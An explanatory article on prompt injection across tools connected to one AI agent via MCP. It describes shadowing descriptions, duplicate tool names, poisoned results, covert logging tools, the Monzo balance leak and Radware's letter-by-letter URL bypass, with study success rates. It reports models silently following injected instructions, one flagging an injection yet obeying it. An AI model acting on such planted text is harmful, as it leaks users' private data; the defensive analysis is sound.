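# Many tools connected to one AI agent: how a compromised tool reaches the others, and connecting tools per task

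## What it means for an agent to have many tools connected

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that can act on what the model writes. When the model writes a request for a file or a bank balance, for example, the software fetches it. A connector links an agent to one outside service, such as an email account or a file store. Anthropic uses this term for its assistant Claude, while OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* uses "apps" for nearly the same thing. Most connectors are built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the protocol, and a tool is one function on that server, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message.

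Before there was a shared protocol, developers wrote a separate adapter for each pairing of a model and a data source. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) call this the M × N problem in *Systematization of Knowledge*. Ten models and fifty data sources would need 500 adapters. With a shared protocol, each model and each data source needs only one implementation, so the total falls to sixty. A user can now add a service in a few clicks, and contributors to the Model Context Protocol wrote in March 2026 that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session.

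For example, a user named Ruth might have an assistant with five connectors: email, calendar, file storage, a bank account and a weather service. The assistant can read and send her mail, change her appointments, open and share her documents, list her transactions, make payments and look up the weather. Ruth asks the assistant to check whether it is raining where she is meeting Tom for lunch and, if so, to tell him they will sit inside.

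### One request from start to finish

In the protocol, the application Ruth types into is called the host. According to the Model Context Protocol's overview (2026), a host creates a separate component, called a client, for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server. Ruth's host therefore runs five clients.

The host first has each client request a list of tools from its server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a tool description and a schema of the inputs. The tool description, written in ordinary language by the connector's maker, tells the model what the tool does and when to call it. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a tool named get_weather, with the description "Get current weather information for a location" and a single input, a city name or zip code. The host merges the five lists into one registry and passes it to the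 model.

The tool descriptions are part of the model's context, which is all the text it reads when it decides what to do next. The context also includes Ruth's question, the host's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the results of any tools the model has already used. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the company's interface builds the system prompt, the block of instructions that governs the model's behaviour, from the tool definitions and any instructions the developer supplies. So a sentence written by a programmer at the weather company ends up in the same prompt as the developer's instructions.

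Then the model picks a tool. Ruth has not told it to use the calendar. The protocol's designers describe tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model finds and calls them based on its own reading of the conversation. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to the protocol, that this choice rests on the description field, which is free text that the protocol does not validate. The descriptions of individual inputs are also free text. The model does not see the code behind get_weather in this exchange, so it has to rely on the maker's description of what the tool does.

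When a model picks a tool, it only produces more text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model outputs a structured request, other software carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. In Ruth's case, the model first requests a calendar search for lunch today. The host matches the tool's name to the calendar server, sends the call there, and adds the result to the context: lunch with Tom, café terrace, Leeds, 12:30. The model rereads the whole context and requests get_weather with "Leeds" as the location. The result shows that it is raining. After another reading, the model requests that the email server send Tom two lines, and once the server confirms, it writes Ruth a reply.

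The email depended on text from both the calendar and the weather service, which is the reason to connect them to the same agent. The bank and the file store contributed nothing, but their descriptions stayed in the context throughout, and the model could have called either at any step. Tom had sent the calendar invitation, so he also wrote part of what the model read.

A host can require a person's approval before making any of these calls. The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call and that applications show the user its inputs before sending it. The protocol leaves the design of the interface to whoever builds the host.

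Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The weather company, for example, cannot query Ruth's bank. But all five servers supply text to one model, which reads it in a single context. The protocol does not govern what happens inside that context, because it covers only the exchange of context and leaves its management to the application.

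### Whose rights the agent uses

Ruth's bank needs evidence of her consent before it shows her transactions to a program. Most online services get this evidence through OAuth, a standard way to give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of the standard, also uses a bank as an example.

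When Ruth connects her bank, the host opens the bank's sign-in page in her browser. She logs in there, so the host never handles her password, and the bank asks her to approve the access. This approval is called the OAuth grant. The browser then returns to the host with a temporary code, which the host exchanges for an access token, a string that represents what she has allowed and for how long. The host attaches the token to every later request.

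A grant has a scope, which limits what the agent can do with the token. A read-only scope on Ruth's file storage would let the agent open documents but not change them. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), clients should request only the scopes they need for their intended operations. How narrow the request is depends largely on the server, because a client that gets no guidance about the operation at hand should request every scope the server lists, on the assumption that the server's maker kept the list short. The specification also requires the client to name the server it wants a token for, and the server to reject tokens meant for any other, so a stolen calendar token would not give access to the bank.

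Some connectors need no grant. Authorization is optional in the protocol, and a weather service with public data can do without a sign-in.

An agent usually acts with the permissions of the person who connected the account. According to Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities*, Claude inherits each person's permissions from the connected service, so it cannot open a file that the person cannot open. Anthropic's training material describes a member who connects an account as "authorizing Claude to act as them". A custom connector with a shared credential, such as one used by a whole team, can instead reach whatever that credential can reach.

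When a payment request arrives with a valid token, the bank can check that Ruth approved the application and that the scope covers payments. The token doesn't show why the agent made the request or whose words prompted it. Some products add a check for this or similar reasons. In ChatGPT, each financial transaction through a plugin needs its own explicit confirmation, in a flow that the financial provider controls, and OpenAI states that a saved permission is not standing permission to trade.

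A grant can also outlast the task it was made for. Access tokens are short-lived so that a leaked one soon stops working, but a service may also issue a refresh token, which the application uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. The service decides how long the refresh token lasts. Hardt and colleagues mention one arrangement that extends its life as long as the application uses it at least once every seven days. Under that arrangement, if Ruth connected her bank in January to sort out her taxes and her assistant has looked at the account every week since, the grant could still be good in June.

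A connector like this one, authorized and switched on whether or not the current task needs it, is a standing connection. Ruth's bank stays connected overnight mostly because of a setting in the host and a stored token. With remote servers, hardly any line stays open between requests. In July the Model Context Protocol (2026) retired the opening handshake and the sessions that older descriptions mention, and each request is now sent independently. The agent can also use these connections while Ruth is away from the keyboard. For example, eligible ChatGPT users can set up a task that starts whenever a new Gmail message arrives.

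### Instructions hidden in the text

So the agent reads text written by many people and acts with Ruth's permissions. Prompt injection exploits this arrangement. An attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads so that the agent will follow them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares this to phishing, except that the attacker fools a model instead of a person.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model may treat the hidden text as an instruction.

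Older software had a similar weakness, which engineers have largely fixed. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. The fix is to send the command and the user's input separately, so that the database can never interpret the input as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far and has no built-in division between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to give some text priority, or mark which parts are data. These measures make attacks harder but don't separate instructions from data the way a database can. David C thinks the flaw may never be completely fixed, and that designers should assume some injections will succeed.

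The effects of an injection then depend on which tools the agent has. David C borrows an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. For an agent that calls tools, the damage to plan for is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. If the text of Tom's invitation had come from a stranger and included a line addressed to the assistant, the stranger would have none of Ruth's passwords or tokens, but the assistant would have tokens for four of her accounts. A cross-tool attack occurs when text from one connector makes the agent misuse another.

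### Authorized, enabled, loaded

People call a tool "connected" when its connector is authorized, enabled or loaded. A connector is authorized when the service has granted access. It is enabled when the agent may use it in the current conversation. It is loaded when its tool descriptions are in the agent's context. During Ruth's lunch request, all five connectors were loaded.

Suppose she asks a similar question the next day, after changing some settings. She has switched off the bank connector for this conversation, as Claude, for example, allows with a toggle for each service. The bank is now only authorized. The model cannot call it, but her grant of access remains in effect and the token is still in storage. File storage is enabled but not loaded, because she left it on and the assistant is set to look for connectors only when a request seems to need them. The calendar, email and weather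 are loaded.

| Connector | Authorized | Enabled | Loaded | What must happen before the agent can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | yes | no | no | Ruth switches it on |
| File storage | yes | yes | no | the agent searches for it and loads it |
| Email | yes | yes | yes | nothing further |
| Calendar | yes | yes | yes | nothing further |
| Weather | no grant needed | yes | yes | nothing further |

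The last column is the one that matters for safety. The agent can reach the bank only if Ruth decides to allow it, but it can reach her files by running a search itself. Anthropic's *Manage Claude's tool access* (2026) presents loading on demand as a way to save space, since every connector's descriptions take up room that documents and conversation could use. This is sensible, and it keeps a connector's text out of the context for a while, but the agent still has permission to use the connector.

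Approval prompts don't change what a connected tool is authorized to do. If Ruth sets her assistant to ask before every payment, the bank connector still has the same access. OpenAI says that changing an app's permission setting changes when ChatGPT asks for approval, but that removing the app's access requires the user to disconnect it or an administrator to disable it.

### Two claims about safety

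In their March post about the labels that servers attach to tools, contributors to the Model Context Protocol claimed that connectors enabled together endanger one another. Whether a tool that searches email is safe, they wrote, depends on what other tools the agent has. They treat risk as a property of the session rather than of any single server. If they are right, Ruth has to judge her weather connector by what else the agent could do after reading text from the weather company, not by whether weather data is sensitive.

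The other claim is that connecting tools per task reduces the danger, because text in the context cannot make the agent use a connector it cannot reach. Connecting per task means enabling only the connectors a task needs and disconnecting them when it ends. OpenAI and Anthropic give similar advice. OpenAI tells users to limit an agent, where possible, to the data the task requires, and suggests browsing while logged out for holiday research that needs no account. Anthropic tells users to disconnect services they no longer need.

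How much it helps to connect only the tools a task needs depends on the task. Ruth's lunch request needs the calendar, the weather and email, so a careful user would leave out the bank and the files. A hidden instruction then couldn't move her money or open her documents. But email would have to stay connected, and it brings strangers' text into the context, holds years of private correspondence, and is an outbound channel, meaning a tool that can send data to someone outside.

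## How one compromised tool reaches the others

The Model Context Protocol keeps Ruth's weather server and her bank's server apart. *Jumping the line*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes two protections that this design is supposed to provide. Connection isolation should stop servers from communicating with each other, so that a break-in at the weather company does not spread. Invocation controls should prevent a tool from causing harm unless the agent calls it with the user's consent.

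Both protections apply to connections between programs, and an attacker can get around them with text. The weather server supplies text to the model, and the model can call the bank server, though the two servers never exchange data directly. Trail of Bits describes the model here as a message relay and an execution proxy.

*TrustShiftProbe* (2026) examines this in agents built on ReAct, a common design for the loop of reasoning, tool calls and results that Ruth's lunch request went through. The host adds every server's result to the context without verifying it.

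A connector is compromised when an attacker controls some of what it sends. The attacker may have written the server, broken into it, or put text where a legitimate server will fetch it. Controlling what the connector sends doesn't let the attacker see Ruth's conversation. In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who knows only the tools on their own server and cannot see the user's request, the system prompt or the other servers' replies. The attacker has to get anything else through the agent.

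### A description that works without its tool

The host can load tool descriptions before the user types anything. If the user then asks the assistant to email an accountant, the description of a compromised get_weather tool is in the context too. A sentence in that description about sending email can change how the model uses the email tool, even if get_weather never runs. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a shadowing attack. In its examples, one tool's description changes the address that another tool contacts or adds a parameter to its calls.

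Trail of Bits tried this with a tool that supposedly reported details of the user's computer. The tool's description falsely claimed that the computer ran an obscure operating system on which every command needed a certain prefix. The prefix was a command that lets every account on the machine read and change the files in the user's home folder. The models and applications that Trail of Bits tested, including Claude Desktop, added the prefix when they used other tools for unrelated requests, so legitimate tools ran the harmful command.

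Approval prompts are a weak defence against this attack. The host has no reason to prompt Ruth about a tool that is never called, so any prompt she sees will be about a tool she trusts. To catch the attack, she would have to read the trusted tool's inputs and know what they should look like. Trail of Bits points out that people often use assistants for work at the edge of their expertise, where they would struggle to notice an odd addition. Some coding applications also let users turn off approval for commands.

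A host could try to remove instructions from tool descriptions before the model reads them, but harmless descriptions are full of instructions too. The scanner in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) looks for instruction patterns, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the paper's 45 attack scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine were flagged for instructions to use a neighbouring tool instead. Hu and colleagues tested a more sensitive detector, which caught 91 of 100 malicious descriptions but also flagged about 86% of the harmless ones.

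### A result that carries instructions

Tool results enter the context while the agent is working, and they can contain an attacker's text even when the server that returns them isn't malicious. A mailbox search, for example, returns whatever strangers have written to Ruth. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a customer support agent that reads tickets through the service Intercom. An attacker submits a ticket containing instructions, and the agent may treat them as part of the job. The attacker has no account on the company's internal databases, but the agent may be able to query them and send the results out through another tool.

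Shen and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 in which attackers added malicious files to public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A developer's AI assistant read one of these files with a tool for browsing repositories. The file's text led the assistant to call a second tool, which sent out data from the developer's private repositories. The attackers needed only the ability to contribute a file to a public project.

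This route works only if the agent reads the attacker's text, whereas a malicious description is present whenever its connector is loaded. But this route doesn't require anyone to install a malicious connector. Ruth could vet all five of her connectors perfectly and still receive an email from a stranger that contains the attacker's text.

### Two tools with one name

Suppose Ruth's email server offers a tool named send_email and an attacker's server offers another with the same name. The host keeps both in a single registry, so it has to handle the name collision. Gaire and colleagues warn of malicious servers that offer altered tools under familiar names. Guo and colleagues add that the attacker can claim in the tool's description that the original is out of date or that the new version is more efficient, so that the model chooses the attacker's tool.

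If the copy takes precedence, the model requests send_email as Ruth asked, and the host routes the call to the attacker's server. The server receives the recipient's address and the full message as ordinary inputs. It could then forward the message, so that Ruth's accountant receives it and replies. The model may never have followed a suspicious instruction, so training it to ignore such instructions would not help much.

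A program can check for duplicate names without interpreting any language. Agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, handle duplicates differently. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, some frameworks' adapters failed or dropped one of the two definitions. Pydantic AI rejected the duplicate and returned an error.

### Inputs that collect other tools' data

A tool normally sees only what the agent passes to it. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists three conditions that a malicious tool must meet to steal information from the agent's context: the agent has to select the tool, the agent has to include the information in the tool's inputs, and the tool's code has to send those inputs to the attacker. The last condition is easy to meet because the attacker writes the code. The other two depend on how the model reads the tool's name, description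 and input labels.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Les Dissonances*, show that an innocent-looking label on a tool's input can be enough to leak private data. They built a tool called LocationValidator to accompany a real tool that finds nearby airports. It was described as checking the location the user had typed, but the label on its input also specified the user's current physical address. When the agent knew the address from its context or earlier tasks, it filled it in. The address left as a normal input to the tool call, so disconnecting Ruth's email would not have prevented this leak.

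The tool also has to run at the right moment. Li and colleagues arrange this by presenting it as a helper for a popular tool. For example, a real tool that searches Yahoo's financial news requires a stock ticker, such as AAPL for Apple. If a helper that converts company names to tickers is available, the agent tends to call it first, even when the underlying model could supply the ticker itself. A helper described as checking results runs afterwards and receives the other tool's output.

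A tool in either position can also alter the data that passes through it, which Li and colleagues call polluting. One of their tools claimed to validate financial data but raised the reported stock price by 10%. In another run, the user wanted Netflix's share price and the attacking tool changed the company to Nike before the lookup. The user receives a false figure that appears to come from a legitimate service. Polluting doesn't require sending data out of the system, so blocking outbound channels would not stop it.

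Li and colleagues wrote a program called Chord to find out how many real tools are vulnerable, and tested 66 tools from the public collections of two frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex. For each target, Chord used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write a matching attack tool, then launched an agent with tasks suited to the target. It tested whether the agent would call the attack tool alongside the target, and whether the attack tool could obtain the target's data and corrupt its input or output. Each test had five rounds.

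The agent called the attack tool alongside 50 of the 66 targets, or about 75%. The attack tool collected data from 48 (72%) and polluted 45 (68%). A target counted as vulnerable if the attack worked in at least one of five rounds, so these percentages measure how many tools an attacker could exploit, not how often an attempt succeeds. When the attack tool was designed to run before its target, it did so in every round for at least half of the vulnerable tools in each collection. Data collection was less reliable when the attack tool ran afterwards, with median success rates of 30% for LangChain tools and 60% for LlamaIndex tools.

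GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones resist many injected instructions. It is less clear whether they resist helpers like these, because a request for a location or a stock ticker doesn't look like an attack. Li and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning were usually more susceptible, because they better understood how the helper related to its target.

### A weather server and a bank balance

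In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) tried a cross-tool attack on one author's real bank account. They added fewer than 25 lines of code to a sample weather server from the protocol's documentation.

Some of those lines defined a tool that sends data to an address at webhook.site, a free service that displays any data sent to it and requires no registration. The rest defined a prompt template, a ready-made request that MCP servers can offer users alongside their tools. The template's text offered personalised weather advice and described the user's bank balance as relevant, because someone short of money might prefer public transport to a taxi. It also described sending the data out as a way to improve the service.

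Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers, was connected to the weather server and to a legitimate server for Monzo, a British bank. The user had authorized the bank connection earlier through OAuth. The attack then went as follows:

1. The user selected the weather server's prompt template, and its text entered Claude's context.
2. Claude found the tool on the Monzo server that reports an account balance.
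3. Claude called that tool, and the balance entered the context.
4. Claude called the weather server's sending tool with the balance, the user's location and the time.

The researchers' web page then displayed a balance of £1,469.36, while the user saw an ordinary weather forecast. The weather server had never contacted the bank, and nobody had stolen a password or token.

Claude Desktop asked the user to approve each tool call, including the one that sent the data out. The user, who was one of the researchers, approved them all. Croce and South assumed, but did not test, that an ordinary person would click through the prompts. They acknowledge that a cautious person might ask why a weather service needs to send data to an outside address. They also point out that a host without these optional prompts could run the same sequence silently.

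The template makes this an easier case than a hidden instruction. The user selected it, so Claude probably had more reason to follow it than to follow a stray line in a forecast. Croce and South also describe a single successful run and give no success rate. Their experiment shows that the attack was possible with a commercial product and under two hours of preparation, but not how often it would work.

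Monzo's refresh token also limited the attack because it expired after 30 hours, so the attacker needed a victim who had signed in recently. Ruth's bank grant renews each time the assistant uses it, so the attacker would have months.

### How often the attacks succeed

Hu and colleagues measured a less noticeable version of the same theft. Their malicious server offered a tool for saving logs, and they used a description on that server to instruct the agent to call the tool after finishing the user's task. The agent was supposed to record the user's request, the name of the server that handled it, that server's response and the agent's reply. The user's 555 requests involved five other servers: GitHub, Mapbox (maps), PayPal, YFinance (stock market data) and Playwright (web browser control).

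The table gives the attack success rate, meaning the share of runs in which the agent made the extra call right after its last legitimate one.

| Server used for the task | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 62.6% | 100% | 99.5% | 84.9% |
| Mapbox | 77.1% | 100% | 99.9% | 86.6% |
| PayPal | 86.0% | 100% | 96.2% | 95.2% |
| YFinance | 84.0% | no valid calls | 99.5% | 89.6% |
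| Playwright | 78.7% | no valid calls | 100% | 93.5% |

GPT-5 could not produce correctly formatted calls for the last two servers, so those results don't measure its resistance. In the other 18 combinations, between 77% and 96% of the recorded fields were accurate. Task completion changed by less than seven percentage points in 16 of the 18, so most users would have received their answers as usual. In the other two, GPT-5 completed about 20 percentage points fewer tasks on GitHub and Mapbox.

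A finished task is therefore poor evidence that nothing went wrong. *What Did You Do Behind My Back?!* distinguishes injections that the agent mentions in its final reply from those it carries out silently, because users get a chance to respond only when the agent mentions the injection. Hu and colleagues also reproduced their attack outside the laboratory, in Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor. In both, the agent finished its GitHub work and then called the logging tool.

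The attack has three preconditions. The malicious server must be enabled at the same time as the server the task needs, the malicious tool's description must be in the model's context, and the host must allow the extra call. Connecting tools per task can remove the first precondition. For example, a user who wants help with a PayPal invoice doesn't need an unrelated connector, and if that connector is off, its description cannot influence the agent. Connecting tools per task does not help if the task needs the malicious connector.

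*Lateral Data Exfiltration in MCP*, a 2026 study from the machine learning conference ICML, also used a covert logging tool. One compromised server obtained data from all the other connected servers. The agent called the logging tool on its own initiative in 90.7% of 360 interactions, and the tool captured every banking operation that involved more than one server.

The study derives what it calls the weakest-link property, in which the security of the least secure server connected to an agent sets an upper limit on the confidentiality of all the data the agent can access. If s₁ to sₙ stand for the security of n connected servers and C for the confidentiality of the data, then C ≤ min(s₁, …, sₙ). By this reasoning, Ruth's bank records are no safer than her weather company's server, however well the bank protects its own systems.

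The property describes what an attacker could obtain if the model follows the injected text and the host allows the resulting calls. If the model usually refuses to follow such text, the data is safer in practice than the weakest server would suggest. The formula also concerns the security of servers, but Ruth's email provider could be very secure and still deliver an attacker's email. When she decides what to connect, she therefore has to consider both who runs each connector and who can write the text it returns.

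Shaikh and Montaruli's study, published in November 2026, is the broadest look at how much the model and framework matter. They tested 18 models in 12 configurations (11 frameworks and OpenAI's plain programming interface) against 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 combinations. In each, the agent was connected to a legitimate server with file and web request tools, and to a malicious server with poisoned text. A shared folder contained a planted secret. The user made one harmless request, and a separate server run by the researchers recorded any data that reached it.

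The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 combinations (22.9%), excluding errors and skipped tests. These successes varied in severity. In 255, the secret reached the researchers' server, and in 487 the agent contacted that server without delivering the secret. In the other 1,371, the agent made a call that the attacker wanted, but nothing reached the researchers' server. Most of those calls went to the malicious server's own tools, which only recorded them. In a real attack, the attacker would already have whatever the agent put in such a call.

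No framework deliberately checked tool descriptions for attacks, and in nine of the 12 configurations attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time. Pydantic AI's rate was lower, at 16.6%, because it rejects duplicate tool names. Fourteen of the 45 scenarios reused the name of a legitimate tool, and Pydantic AI blocked these before the model received any text, which accounted for 250 of its 619 successful defences. Rejecting duplicate names did not protect against the other attacks, which succeeded in 123 of 492 cases, or 25%, about the same rate as in the other frameworks.

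The AG2 framework had an attack success rate of only 4.6%, because the component that executes calls rarely completed the outbound request. The models still generated the malicious call, so Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as a secure choice. The smolagents framework, which presents tools to the model as pieces of program code, had the highest rate, 34.4%.

The choice of model made a much larger difference. Amazon's Nova Pro failed in 49.7% of its tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 14.5%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.5% and Claude Fable 5 in 0.4%, or 2 of 465. Claude Sonnet 5 failed ten times, and in four of those it identified the text as a prompt injection but made the tool call anyway.

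The best of these results are better than those of the models in Hu and colleagues' table, but they don't show how a model would do against a new attack. Shaikh and Montaruli based their scenarios on published techniques and used the same ones for every model. They note that a low failure rate may partly reflect exposure to similar attacks during training. GPT-OSS-120B, the one model in both studies, failed in 38.1% of Shaikh and Montaruli's tests and in 85% to 95% of Hu and colleagues'. The setups differ in several ways, but a likely reason for the gap is that Shaikh and Montaruli often asked the agent to send a secret file to a strange address, while Hu and colleagues asked for a routine-looking log entry.

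The wording of a malicious description also affects how often the attack succeeds. Hu and colleagues tested different wordings on GPT-4o. The best version that only told the agent to use the logging tool succeeded 12.4% of the time. The best version that also said when to call the tool, gave a reason and made the call sound mandatory succeeded 66.8% of the time. Benchmarks usually test a fixed set of descriptions, but a real attacker can keep rewriting one until it works.

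It's also unclear who should fix the problem. The US National Security Agency describes the protocol's design as flexible and underspecified, and says its security model lags behind its adoption. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five vulnerability reports to four organisations, which rejected them all. The maintainers of the protocol's development kit said hosts should review tool calls. LangChain said its library is meant to pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft said an attacker would already have to control the server, and that Microsoft's documentation describes such servers as trusted. Deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet a third-party server as they would any other outside service, but it agreed to make this clearer in its documentation.

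## How trustworthy connectors combine into a leak

An attacker's text can reach the agent through one trustworthy connector and direct the agent to misuse other trustworthy connectors, so the attack doesn't require a malicious one.

A tool that queries a database and a tool that sends email may each comply with every security policy, but an agent with both can email confidential records to someone who shouldn't have them. Shen and colleagues call this connector chaining.

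### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", named the dangerous combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An agent has the trifecta if it can access private data, reads untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker might control), and can communicate externally in a way that could leak the data.

When an agent has all three, an attacker can use a single email or web page to tell the agent what data to look for and where to send it. This kind of theft fails if any one is missing. For example, an agent that can't reach private data has nothing worth stealing, and an agent that reads only Ruth's own words never sees the attacker's instruction.

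Outbound channels are the easiest of the three to overlook. An email tool is an obvious one, but Willison points out that any tool that makes a web request can leak data, even if it only loads an image. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can contain data as well as a destination, and that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. If an attacker gets the agent to open an address with Ruth's account number at the end, the attacker can read the number in the log.

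Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found leaks of this kind between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the outbound channel. They could do this because each controlled its own product, but when a user combines connectors from several makers, no maker controls the whole setup. Ruth's email provider, for example, doesn't know that she has also connected her bank. Willison concludes that people who mix tools must themselves avoid combinations that allow such leaks. He is suspicious of filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because he considers that a failing grade in web security.

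### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a rule for designing agents. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's third ingredient. Deleting a file or making a payment changes state, even if no information leaves.

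Some tasks need all three. For these, Meta advises starting a new session with a fresh context, or else having a person approve the agent's actions or checking them in another reliable way. Without one of these, the agent should not run on its own.

The fresh context matters because a hidden instruction stays in the conversation after the agent has read it. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to summarise a web page, then switches off web access and connects her bank. The page's text is still in the context, and the model rereads it before every call to the bank. Switching connectors between tasks therefore gives much less protection if she stays in the same conversation.

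Meta allows an agent's properties to change within a session, but only in one direction. An agent could start with access to the open web but not to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An instruction from the web might still make it read the wrong file, but the agent could not send the contents anywhere. If it later regained the ability to communicate, the attacker's text and the private data would both be in its context, and the data could leak.

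Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary Email-Bot, which reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email could contain instructions to collect private messages and forward them. To guard against this, the designer could let the bot read only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, or let it send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The bot could also run in a test environment with no real inbox, but then it couldn't help anyone manage their email. Restricting senders can fail because a friend can forward a stranger's text.

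In *New prompt injection papers* (November 2025), Willison objected to one part of the rule. Meta's diagram marked it as safe to combine untrusted input with the ability to change state, but an agent with no private data can still do damage if an attacker controls what it changes. Meta presents the rule as protection against the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and acknowledges that a design that follows it can still fail, for example if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

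### Counting the routes

Each theft of this kind needs a source of untrusted text to bring the instruction in, a private source to supply the data and an outbound channel to carry the data out. One of each makes a route, so an agent with 3 sources of untrusted text, 4 private sources and 2 outbound channels has up to 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 routes.

Ruth's connectors produce these numbers, assuming that the bank and the weather service return no text written by strangers:

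| Connector | Private data | Untrusted text | Outbound channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | yes | messages from anyone | sending a message |
| File storage | yes | documents that others share | sharing a document |
| Calendar | yes | invitations | none |
| Bank account | yes | none | none |
| Weather | none | none | none |

If Ruth gives the assistant read-only access to her email and files, she removes both outbound channels and leaves 4 × 3 × 0 = 0 routes. The assistant can still read everything it could before. Disconnecting the bank instead leaves 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 routes. Disconnecting email leaves only 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, because email appears in every column. Disconnecting the weather service makes no difference.

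For the lunch request, Ruth needs the calendar, the weather and email, which gives 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 routes. Connecting only those tools would have removed 20 of the 24 routes. The remaining four all lead out through email.

The count is accurate only if it includes every channel. If Ruth's calendar tool can invite guests, an invitation could carry data to a stranger, and her five connectors have 36 routes instead of 24. The count also gives every route equal weight, but *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found that some are more usable than others.

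The researchers first surveyed 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP servers. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions, and three reviewers checked the results. The researchers then ran the suspicious tools to see what they could do. They confirmed that 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could reach private data and 190 could send data out. Of the 1,062 tools with at least one of these abilities, 1,043 had exactly one and only two had all three. The true totals are probably higher, since about 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers could not readily obtain.

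Zhao and colleagues then built ten chains of three tools, one to fetch outside text, one to read private data and one to send it out, and tried to steal data through them. In nine of the chains, the three tools came from different servers. The user made a routine request in the code editor Cursor, such as fetching a web page, and the fetched text contained instructions to read private data with the second tool and send it with the third. The researchers had switched off Cursor's approval prompts.

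Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten attempts, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The most successful chain, which combined a web fetcher, local files and Gmail, leaked in eight of its ten attempts. The one that never leaked combined a web scraper, a project planner and a tool for creating folders in a record collection. Zhao and colleagues think a model is less likely to follow an instruction that combines tools with so little in common. If so, the overall success rate understates the risk from a set of office connectors, because people often use email, files and calendars together for legitimate reasons.

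Whether the attack worked also depended heavily on the model. The researchers repeated the web, files and Gmail attack with several models, five applications and three wordings of the hidden instruction. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each leaked in none of 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in 53 of 75. The application sometimes changed the result. GPT-4.1 leaked in none of 15 attempts in the chat application Cherry Studio, but in nine of 15 in OpenAI's Codex. As with malicious tool descriptions, a real attacker could keep trying new wordings.

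### When the mailbox is all the attacker needs

An email connector can supply all three ingredients by itself. Zhao and colleagues' tenth chain used only tools from a Microsoft 365 server. An email contained instructions to list old messages and send them on, and the agent did so in three of ten attempts.

Besides email, Willison gives the example of GitHub's official server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private repositories, and publish what it found there in a proposed change. Disconnecting every other service would not have prevented a leak in either case. The user would have had to remove one of the connector's abilities, such as sending, or keep strangers' text away from it.

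In *ZombieAgent* (January 2026), the security company Radware describes an attack that starts with one email to a ChatGPT user. The email contains hidden instructions, perhaps in white text on a white background. When the user later asks ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, ChatGPT reads the inbox, finds the email and follows the instructions. Data leaves from OpenAI's servers before the user sees anything, so the user can't intervene.

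Earlier attacks had made ChatGPT add stolen data to the end of a web address, so OpenAI had restricted it to opening addresses exactly as given. Radware got around this by listing a ready-made address for every letter and digit, and one for a space. To send the name "Zvika Doe", ChatGPT opened the address ending in z, then the one ending in v, and so on. Numbered copies of each address preserved the order of the letters.

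Radware demonstrated the attack mainly with Gmail, but it could also reach the user's chat history, stored memories and data from other connected services, including Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub. The instructions could also have come through any service that ChatGPT could read, for example in a shared document or a support ticket. This is why three of Ruth's connectors appear in the first two columns of the table.

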